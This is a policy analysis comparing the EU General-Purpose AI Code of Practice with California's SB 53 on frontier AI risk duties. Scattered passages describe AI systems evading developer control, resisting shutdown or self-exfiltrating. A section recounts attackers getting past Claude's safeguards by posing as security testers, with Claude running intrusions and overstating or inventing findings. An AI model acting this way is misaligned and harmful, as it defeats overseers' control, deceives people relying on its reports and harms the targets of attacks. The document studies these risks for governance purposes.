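# The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53: where frontier AI risk duties overlap and where they diverge

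## What the Code and SB 53 are, and whom they bind

The European Union and California both regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models, and both address the risk of very large-scale harm, such as from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act, a regulation that applies in every member state. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") that describes how a company can meet the Act's duties on severe risk. California's duties come from a single statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

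The Code and SB 53 apply to much the same companies. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research organisation METR, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Signing the Code is voluntary, whereas SB 53 binds every company that meets its definitions.

### Article 55 and the Code

The binding text in the EU is Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into other companies' products. Systemic risk is the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect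 the models against theft and tampering.

Article 55 lets providers choose how to show that they comply. In the wording Kodama and Chen quote, a provider can adhere to an approved code of practice, comply with a harmonised European standard, or "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". Harmonised standards for general-purpose models do not exist yet, so for now a provider can either sign the code or show compliance another way. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a bridge until the standards are adopted.

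Independent experts drafted the code of practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers covered by Article 55, so a company can be a signatory without having any duties on severe risk.

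The main benefit of signing is predictability. The European Commission undertook to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Bertuzzi also reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). The underlying law is the same for everyone. A signatory that drops one of the Code's measures does not break a statute by that alone, but it loses its easiest way to prove compliance with Article 55.

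### SB 53

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group to advise on a new approach. Legislators softened SB 53 before passing it. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, reports that the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The Legislature enacted the bill as Chapter 138 of the statutes of 2025.

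SB 53 binds developers directly, with no code or standard in between. Developers still write much of the content of their duties, because the largest companies must publish their own frontier AI framework and then follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

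### Thresholds

Legislators in both places use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in for capability. The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is a presumption, so a provider whose model reaches it owes the Article 55 duties unless the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, grants a waiver. California's threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. The text that the California Department of Technology reproduces defines one as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications.

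SB 53 then divides developers by revenue, which Article 55 does not do. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company therefore counts as large. A developer's status can also change from one year to the next. For example, a start-up with revenue of $400 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

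The duties also have different triggers. Kodama and Chen write that the EU duties apply to a model that a company deploys in the EU, whereas SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, even if the model is never released.

The California definition leaves it unclear whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model must count the computing that went into the original. The count includes changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, an open-weight model. If the count is cumulative, fine-tuning Qwen for customer service might technically make Airbnb a frontier developer. If it is not, application companies such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune open models close to the frontier without being covered by the statute.

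### Four kinds of developer

The thresholds and the choice about signing produce four typical positions.

| Developer | Duties under Article 55 | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Large signatory, model above 10^26 operations | All, with the Code as the means of proof | All |
| Small company (group revenue of $500 million or less), model above 10^26 | All, through the Code or other adequate means | A basic set, without a framework |
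| Company of any size, largest model between 10^25 and 10^26 | All, through the Code or other adequate means | None |
| Large company that has not signed, model above 10^26 | All, through other adequate means | All |

A large developer that has signed the Code prepares two parallel sets of documents. For the EU, it writes a Safety and Security Framework and gives the AI Office a detailed Model Report on each model. For California, it publishes a frontier AI framework, publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model, and sends state officials summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Both regimes also require it to report incidents.

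A small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has the same duties in the EU as Google. In California, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, SB 53's term for a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a single incident. But the civil penalty clause, in the text at Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), covers only a "large frontier developer", so a well-funded start-up with little revenue faces no civil penalty under the statute for breaching these duties.

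Coverage differs most for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A company whose largest model falls in this range must meet all of Article 55's obligations but has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue, until it starts training a model above 10^26 operations. California's legislature deliberately excluded these companies. In its findings, it refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledges that such companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

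Meta is the well-known example of a large company that has not signed the code. Kroet (2025) reported its refusal when the first companies signed, and it was still not on the Commission's list in September 2026. Refusing to sign does not change a company's duties in California, but in the EU it shifts the work of proving compliance onto the company. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission asks non-signatories to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis". In such an analysis, the company compares its measures with those in the code and accounts for the differences.

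The words "for instance" leave room for other forms of explanation. Still, according to the guidelines, non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to run evaluations throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will understand less of what they do. Meta's lawyers therefore need to know the Code about as well as a signatory's lawyers do. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it is in the same position as the other signatories on severe risk but must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

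### Dates and authorities

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce it begins one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), which means 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), so California could seek penalties seven months before the Commission could.

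In the EU, the AI Office handles nearly all oversight and enforcement. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's access to the market.

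The AI Office first used these powers within a month, sending binding requests for information on 29 August 2026 (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response.

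California divides responsibility for SB 53 among several agencies. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives incident reports and the summaries on internal use, both of which developers file through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The Attorney General enforces the penalties, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the statute. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions. SB 53 gives none of these agencies the power to keep a model off the market.

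### Maximum penalties

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework.

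For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, while the maximum California penalty is $1 million per violation. California's Attorney General would have to prove 1,500 violations, each penalized at the full amount, to reach the EU figure. The number of violations is hard to predict because SB 53 has no rule on whether a framework that stays unpublished for thirty days counts as one violation or thirty. Even if it counted as thirty, the penalty would be at most $30 million.

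### The position in December 2026

The list of signatories has shrunk, but the largest developers on it have stayed. Kroet counted 26 companies at the start. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page showed 28 in April 2026 and 21 in September, with xAI listed separately both times. Eight names had gone, including Lawise and Humane Technology, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI remained. The September page gave no reason for the departures. It still had the July 2025 text and listed no amendment.

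In the United States the larger uncertainty is federal pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still reported an absence of comprehensive federal legislation, so SB 53 binds in full.

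The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It uses SB 53's own threshold of 10^26 operations, and section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The first and last of those subjects make up most of SB 53. (The word "new" might spare a statute already in force, but that is a thin thing to rely on.)

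On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the clause a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text is not yet out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him once the Democrats take over both chambers in January. If the clause became a floor, someone would have to decide for each duty whether SB 53 is stricter than the federal rule.

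Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Illinois has adopted SB 315, one of several state frameworks that Ziosi traces to SB 53's example.

California may also change its own thresholds. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It stopped taking public input on 1 June 2026, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official register entry for this advice, showed no report on file in August. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, whether a company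 can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The statute lets the department only recommend changes, although Lawfare says it can update the definition itself. Any change to the 10^26 figure, or to the treatment of companies that fine-tune other people's models, needs a new act of the legislature.

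## Which harms a developer must assess

A company covered by both regimes must decide which harms count before it can write a framework or test a model. SB 53 sets a numerical threshold and a closed list of things the model might do. The EU definition has no numbers, and the Code requires signatories to always assess four named risks and then look for others. Kodama and Chen describe the two scopes as "somewhat different", which is fair for weapons and loss of control, but the scopes differ widely on political persuasion and on cyberattacks that people direct.

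### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

The definition is one long sentence, and a risk must satisfy all of it. According to the copy of the statute at AGORA, the risk must be foreseeable and material. Something the developer does with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) must materially contribute to the harm. The harm must be either death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

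- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

Theft includes "theft by false pretense", which takes in many frauds.

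In the statute, the casualty and damage threshold applies to all three kinds of conduct. A model that might copy itself to an outside server, for example, poses a catastrophic risk only if more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage could foreseeably follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a privacy think tank, mistakenly lists the threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which would mean that a model that evaded control posed a catastrophic risk whatever the consequences.

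The statute defines twelve terms, but not "foreseeable", "serious injury", "cyberattack" or "single incident". Developers therefore have to interpret these themselves, knowing that the act requires courts to construe it liberally in favour of its purposes. The required likelihood seems fairly low. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts it with New York's RAISE Act as it stood before the governor signed it, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A one-in-a-hundred chance that a model helps somebody make a nerve agent may well be a foreseeable and material risk, even though the harm is not probable.

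Storage matters because of theft. A model that sits unreleased on a company's servers can still contribute to a catastrophe if someone steals it.

Property may be tangible or intangible, so stolen source code and destroyed databases can count towards the $1 billion threshold, but loss of equity value cannot. If an attack cost a bank $300 million in stolen funds and repairs and reduced its market value by $4 billion, only the $300 million would count, leaving the incident well below the threshold.

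### What SB 53 excludes

The definition excludes three more kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model outputs, if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, but not of state agencies or foreign governments. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This third exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires material contribution.

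Legislators added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity value to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous capability has legal significance in California only if it could lead to harm on the required scale.

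### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the definition in its first appendix. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and users through which a model passes.

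The Code sets no minimum number of victims and does not require a single incident, so many small harms can add up to a systemic risk. Signatories must judge significance for themselves. The appendix gives them six features to consider, such as whether the harm could outpace any response, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause much of it. When in doubt, they are to go by the harm's probability and severity.

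The reference to fundamental rights has no counterpart in SB 53. If landlords across Europe used one model to screen tenants and it discriminated by ethnicity, SB 53 would not apply because nobody would die and no property would be lost. Under the AI Act, the risk could be systemic. A developer might object that much weaker models discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. This objection has some merit, but a signatory would have to show that its model's greater capability does not make the problem materially worse, for instance by leading landlords to trust it with more decisions.

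### The four risks that signatories always assess

The Code removes some of this uncertainty by treating four risks as systemic for every model within its scope:

- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by making it significantly easier for malicious actors to obtain weapons or materials.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
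- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A signatory must analyse each of these risks, even if it believes its model is harmless in that respect. It may then conclude that the risk is acceptable.

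The Code's wording is broader than SB 53's even where both cover the same subject. An accidental release from a legitimate laboratory that relied on a model's advice falls under CBRN in the Code, while SB 53 requires a weapon. A model that resists being shut down also raises a loss-of-control risk under the Code, even before anyone has estimated how many people it could hurt.

### How signatories find other risks

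Measure 2.1 of the Code explains how to identify systemic risks beyond the four. The signatory first lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents, and relevant information from the AI Office.

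The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list and decides which ones are systemic. Besides a model's capabilities, the sources include its tendency to hallucinate and the degree of human oversight over its use, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. For each systemic risk, including the four, Measure 2.2 requires scenarios showing how the harm might come about.

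Signatories must therefore consider every risk on the long list, but they use their own judgment to decide which belong on the short list. A company must consider non-human welfare, for example, but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to animals, provided it uses a structured process to reach that conclusion. Some developers' existing documents did not meet this standard in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's framework attributed its choice of risk areas to "early research" and described no formal method for identifying them.

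### A cyberattack that people direct

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and breached a few. They got past the model's training by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Claude then scanned networks, wrote exploit code, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data it extracted.

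Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that cybersecurity critics were sceptical of the figure. Under SB 53, the percentage matters less than the fact that people chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

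An attack counts as unsupervised under SB 53 only if there was no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision. The operators' supervision looks meaningful, although one could argue that ten minutes' review of four hours' work is a formality. They could have stopped each attack by withholding approval, and Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so someone had to check its results. Claude also did not evade anyone's control in the ordinary sense, because it did what its users told it to do, and it was the users who deceived Anthropic.

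The campaign probably falls below the threshold as well. Anthropic reports no injuries and gives no damage figure. Stolen designs are intangible property, but it is debatable whether a company "loses" data that a spy has only copied. It is also unclear whether intrusions at several organisations count as a single incident.

SB 53 addresses risks, however, and a past attack can make a worse one foreseeable. A developer that read Anthropic's account would have to ask whether its own model could run such a campaign without human approval and cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would therefore test much the same capabilities as a signatory. SB 53 still doesn't cover an attack that people continue to direct, even if it shuts down a power grid and kills hundreds. This is a serious gap, since a state's hackers will often want to choose their own targets and decide when to strike.

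The Code's cyber offence risk covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whether or not a person approves each step, so a signatory must assess the kind of campaign that Anthropic disclosed.

### Mass political persuasion

In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee warned that covert persuasion by chatbots could undermine democratic institutions if used at scale. It described an experiment on Reddit in which researchers secretly used chatbots that posed as real people to try to change users' minds on contentious topics. One bot claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement.

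California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover manipulation in itself. If a political party used a model to send ten million voters false messages tailored to their fears, and won the election as a result, nobody would have died and no property would have been lost. Even if a riot followed and killed 60 people, the model would not have done anything on California's list, which does not include incitement or election offences. Persuasion matters in California only as a means to an act on that list, such as when a model talks an employee into releasing it from its developer's control.

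Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, so a signatory must always assess the election case. It is hard to say when persuasion becomes distortion. The Code gives particular weight to extended conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A party that uses a model to draft leaflets under its own name is probably campaigning. Using thousands of invented personas to hold private conversations with voters would almost certainly be manipulation.

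Harmful manipulation is the clearest difference in subject matter between the regimes, and developers have treated it differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's framework included it in November 2025. OpenAI's tracked categories at that time were biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. As a signatory to the Code, OpenAI has to assess manipulation elsewhere if it keeps those categories.

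### Weapons information that is already public

If a model repeats a protocol for a dangerous pathogen that anyone can find in a journal, SB 53 excludes the risk from that information. The exclusion is harder to apply when the model does more than repeat published information. The Assembly committee described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialised training create a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the students had identified four candidates, and the chatbots had explained how to make them and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders.

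Each of those facts may have been public, but the exclusion requires the information to be available in a substantially similar form, and facts scattered across the literature are not very similar to an hour of tailored advice. The exclusion is also limited to information, and help with a failed experiment, adapted to what the user has just described, is closer to the expert-level assistance that the statute covers. The exclusion also does not apply if the only other source is a rival's chatbot, because the other source cannot be a foundation model.

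The Code's list of specified risks has no exclusion for public information. A signatory must assess whether the model makes it significantly easier to obtain a weapon or significantly increases the potential impact. Public availability is good evidence that it does not, and Samwald and colleagues include web searches and literature reviews among the ways to gather such evidence. The two regimes will often lead to the same conclusion about a textbook fact, but a signatory must consider that fact in its CBRN analysis, while a developer under SB 53 can set it aside once the exclusion applies.

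### Thousands of small frauds

Suppose that a model running on its own defrauds 8,000 people of $150,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. This is unsupervised theft by false pretense, and the loss exceeds the threshold, but SB 53 applies only if the frauds count as a single incident.

A series of frauds is arguably a single incident if one agent carries them out as one operation, with the same method and over a short period. Most people would regard a computer worm that infects thousands of companies as one incident, and the instruction to construe the act liberally also supports this reading. But the word "single" must exclude something. If hundreds of unconnected criminals each use the model to run their own scams, the frauds have only the model in common, and SB 53 almost certainly does not apply, however large the total.

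In the EU, the number of incidents does not matter. Wide distribution of the harm even supports a finding of systemic risk, because the impact must be able to spread at scale. It is less clear which risk to assess. Deceiving thousands of people through personalised messages could count as harmful manipulation, though a signatory might argue that the drafters had beliefs and politics in mind, not bank transfers. The signatory should then still identify the frauds under Measure 2.1 as a risk to economic security. It could conclude that they are not significant enough for the EU market, but that would be hard to defend for losses above $1 billion.

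### Extortion by an unsupervised model

California's SB 53 lists extortion among the harms a developer must assess. For example, a developer must treat a model's threat to publish a hospital group's patient records as a catastrophic risk if the model acts without meaningful supervision and could foreseeably extract more than $1 billion. The amount is the hardest condition to meet, since few victims could pay that much in a single incident.

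Extortion is not one of the Code's four specified risks. If the model extorted the hospitals against its user's wishes and nobody could stop it, that would be loss of control. If it broke into the hospitals' systems to get the records, the developer would consider it under cyber offence. But none of the four risks clearly applies if a criminal gives the model records he already has and leaves it to collect the money unsupervised. The model is following its user's instructions, and he could shut it down at any time. It does not hack anyone, and it relies on a threat instead of deception.

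A signatory could still find the risk through Measure 2.1. The appendix lists "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or the legally protected interests of others, among the model tendencies that can lead to systemic risk. Extortion on this scale would also threaten public security. But the signatory itself has to identify the risk and decide that it is systemic.

### Does California's list fall inside the EU's?

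The Code's four specified risks do not cover everything on California's list, because the list includes crimes that a model might commit unsupervised. However, the wider EU definition covers the list in nearly every realistic case.

| Conduct in SB 53 | Closest specified risk in the Code | What may fall outside that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a CBRN weapon | CBRN | Little or nothing |
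| Unsupervised cyberattack | Cyber offence | A crude attack that happens to cause great damage |
| Unsupervised murder or assault | Loss of control | Violence that the user ordered and could still stop |
| Unsupervised extortion | Loss of control or cyber offence | Extortion that the user ordered and that involves no hacking |
| Unsupervised theft | Cyber offence or harmful manipulation | Theft without hacking or large-scale deception |
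| Evading control | Loss of control | Little or nothing |

The two regimes may also differ in geographic scope. SB 53 does not say where the victims must be, whereas a systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market. A disaster confined to Los Angeles could therefore count as catastrophic under SB 53 without being systemic under EU rules. This should rarely matter for a risk assessment, because a model that can help someone attack a city in California can usually help them attack one in the EU.

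### What a developer adds

A developer that starts from the Code has little to add for California. It should write scenarios in which an unsupervised model commits murder, assault, extortion or theft, and check which of its risks could exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It can ignore SB 53's exclusions, since they only reduce what it has to cover.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that aims to satisfy both regimes, always selects the EU Code's four risks for assessment and adds others according to their scale and their connection to advanced capabilities. Those four do not include the crimes that SB 53 covers when a model commits them without meaningful human supervision. A company that adopts the template should name these crimes, because otherwise it is relying on catching them in its general review of risks to safety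 and security.

A developer that starts from SB 53 has much more to do to meet the Code. It must add harmful manipulation, cyberattacks directed by people, and accidents with CBRN materials to its assessment. It must also drop the casualty and damage threshold, consider the risks from public information and government use that SB 53 excludes, and apply the Measure 2.1 process to risks ranging from privacy to concentration of power. Its existing tests for weapons and autonomous hacking will still be useful, but it will probably need new expertise to assess risks to fundamental rights.

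Anthropic's published descriptions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for SB 53 and other regulations, show the same difference. Anthropic's summary in its December 2025 announcement of the framework listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic was saying that the framework also covered harmful manipulation. Either the company had added that risk in the meantime, or its first summary, written for an announcement about California, had left it out.

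## What the framework document must contain

Under both SB 53 and the Code, a developer must write down how it will deal with the harms it has to assess. Both regimes took this idea from industry. Companies began publishing frontier safety policies in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so by December 2025. The first edition of that survey, from August 2024, noted that every policy it covered used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Frameworks under SB 53 and the Code must now include such thresholds.

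Because of this shared origin, a company can use much of the same text in its EU and California frameworks. The regimes differ mainly in how much a company has to justify. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to ten topics and then follow that approach. The Code adds more topics, requires reasons for the main choices, and forbids a signatory to go ahead with a model unless it has found the risks acceptable.

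### Ten topics and their counterparts

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added a chapter on frontier models to the state's Business and Professions Code. In AGORA's copy, section 22757.12(a) lists the ten topics that a California framework must cover.

Measure 1.1 of the Code lists a general item, a high-level description of the signatory's current and planned processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, followed by several specific ones. The table follows METR's reading, given in the key to its example framework, that the general item covers Commitments 2 to 6 of the Code, which run from identifying risks to protecting the model against theft. "Matched" means that one passage can serve both the Code and SB 53. "Partly matched" means that the EU text needs an addition before it satisfies SB 53.

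| Topic | SB 53, section 22757.12(a) | The Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | (1) How the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | No item in Measure 1.1 | California only |
| Thresholds | (2) How it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Measures 1.1(2)(a) and 4.1: measurable risk tiers | Matched |
| Mitigations | (3) How it applies mitigations based on its assessments | Measure 1.1(2)(b), Commitments 5 and 6: safeguards for each tier | Matched |
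| Decision to proceed | (4) How it reviews assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | Measures 4.1 and 4.2 | Matched |
| Third parties | (5) How it uses them to assess risks and mitigations | General description only | Partly matched |
| Updates | (6) How it revises the framework, and when a model counts as substantially modified | Measures 1.1(4) and 1.3: revising the framework | Partly matched |
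| Security | (7) How it secures unreleased model weights | Commitment 6 | Matched |
| Incidents | (8) How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Measures 1.1(3) and 8.1: who manages the response | Partly matched |
| Governance | (9) Internal practices that ensure it carries out these processes | Measure 1.1(3), Commitment 8 | Matched |
| Internal use | (10) How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use | Measures 1.1 and 4.2 cover models in use, without a separate account | Partly matched |
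| Trigger points for lighter evaluations | None | Measure 1.1(1) | EU only |
| Reasons why the criteria keep risk acceptable | None | Measures 1.1(2)(a) and 4.1 | EU only |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | None | Measure 1.1(2)(c) | EU only |
| Influence of outside actors | None | Measure 1.1(2)(d) | EU only |

Some of the matched rows differ in detail. The Code's security commitment, Commitment 6, exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. SB 53 has no such exemption, so a large developer whose best model is exempt under the Code must still explain in its California framework how it protects unreleased weights.

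The Code is much more specific about governance than SB 53. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code presumes that a signatory complies if a board committee oversees risk management, the executives who run research or products own the risks, an executive who runs neither monitors them, and someone like a head of internal audit checks the result. A company organised this way can satisfy both regimes with one description of its structure. A company whose head of research also monitors risk could describe that arrangement in its California framework, but it would lose the EU presumption of compliance.

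The third-party row is only partly matched because SB 53 covers third-party assessment of both the risks and whether the mitigations work. An EU framework that describes only how third parties test a model for dangerous capabilities needs another sentence or two on whether they also test the mitigations.

### Describing an approach and meeting a standard

SB 53's list requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic, but it does not require the approach to be a good one. For example, a company could address the fifth topic, the use of outside evaluators, by writing that it hires them only when its own staff lack the expertise, and that so far its staff have never lacked it.

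SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a page of general principles would not qualify. A court that construes the act liberally might also reject a token answer. But it probably could not derive a minimum number of evaluators or level of security from the word "approaches".

In SB 53's findings, the legislature noted that not all developers report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient" and called for standardized reporting. The ten topics standardize what companies write about, but companies still decide how strict their rules are. Because they must comply with the framework they publish, each promise is binding, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

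Commitment 1 of the EU Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. METR quotes the Code's definition of the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available at the time. The standard therefore rises as competitors improve, and a framework that met it in July 2025 may fall short two years later if left unchanged.

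If the definition is read literally, signatories cannot all meet it, because they cannot all be ahead of what signatories accept as best. Once they all adopt a new technique, it becomes best practice and is no longer enough. The AI Office will presumably apply the term with some tolerance, especially since the recitals say that scrutiny and documentation should be proportionate to the risk. Measure 10.1 still requires signatories to keep their justification for any best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method they rely on, in case the AI Office asks for it.

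Measure 1.2 then requires signatories to put the framework into practice. At least before placing a model on the market, the signatory goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model.
2. It analyses each one.
3. It determines whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The signatory can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still fit the model.

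The strictest rule, Measure 4.2, allows a signatory to continue developing a model, make it available or use it only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, before proceeding, it must act, for example by withholding the model, restricting its licence or recalling it, and then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same applies if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Because the measure covers development, it can require a company to stop a training run as well as a launch.

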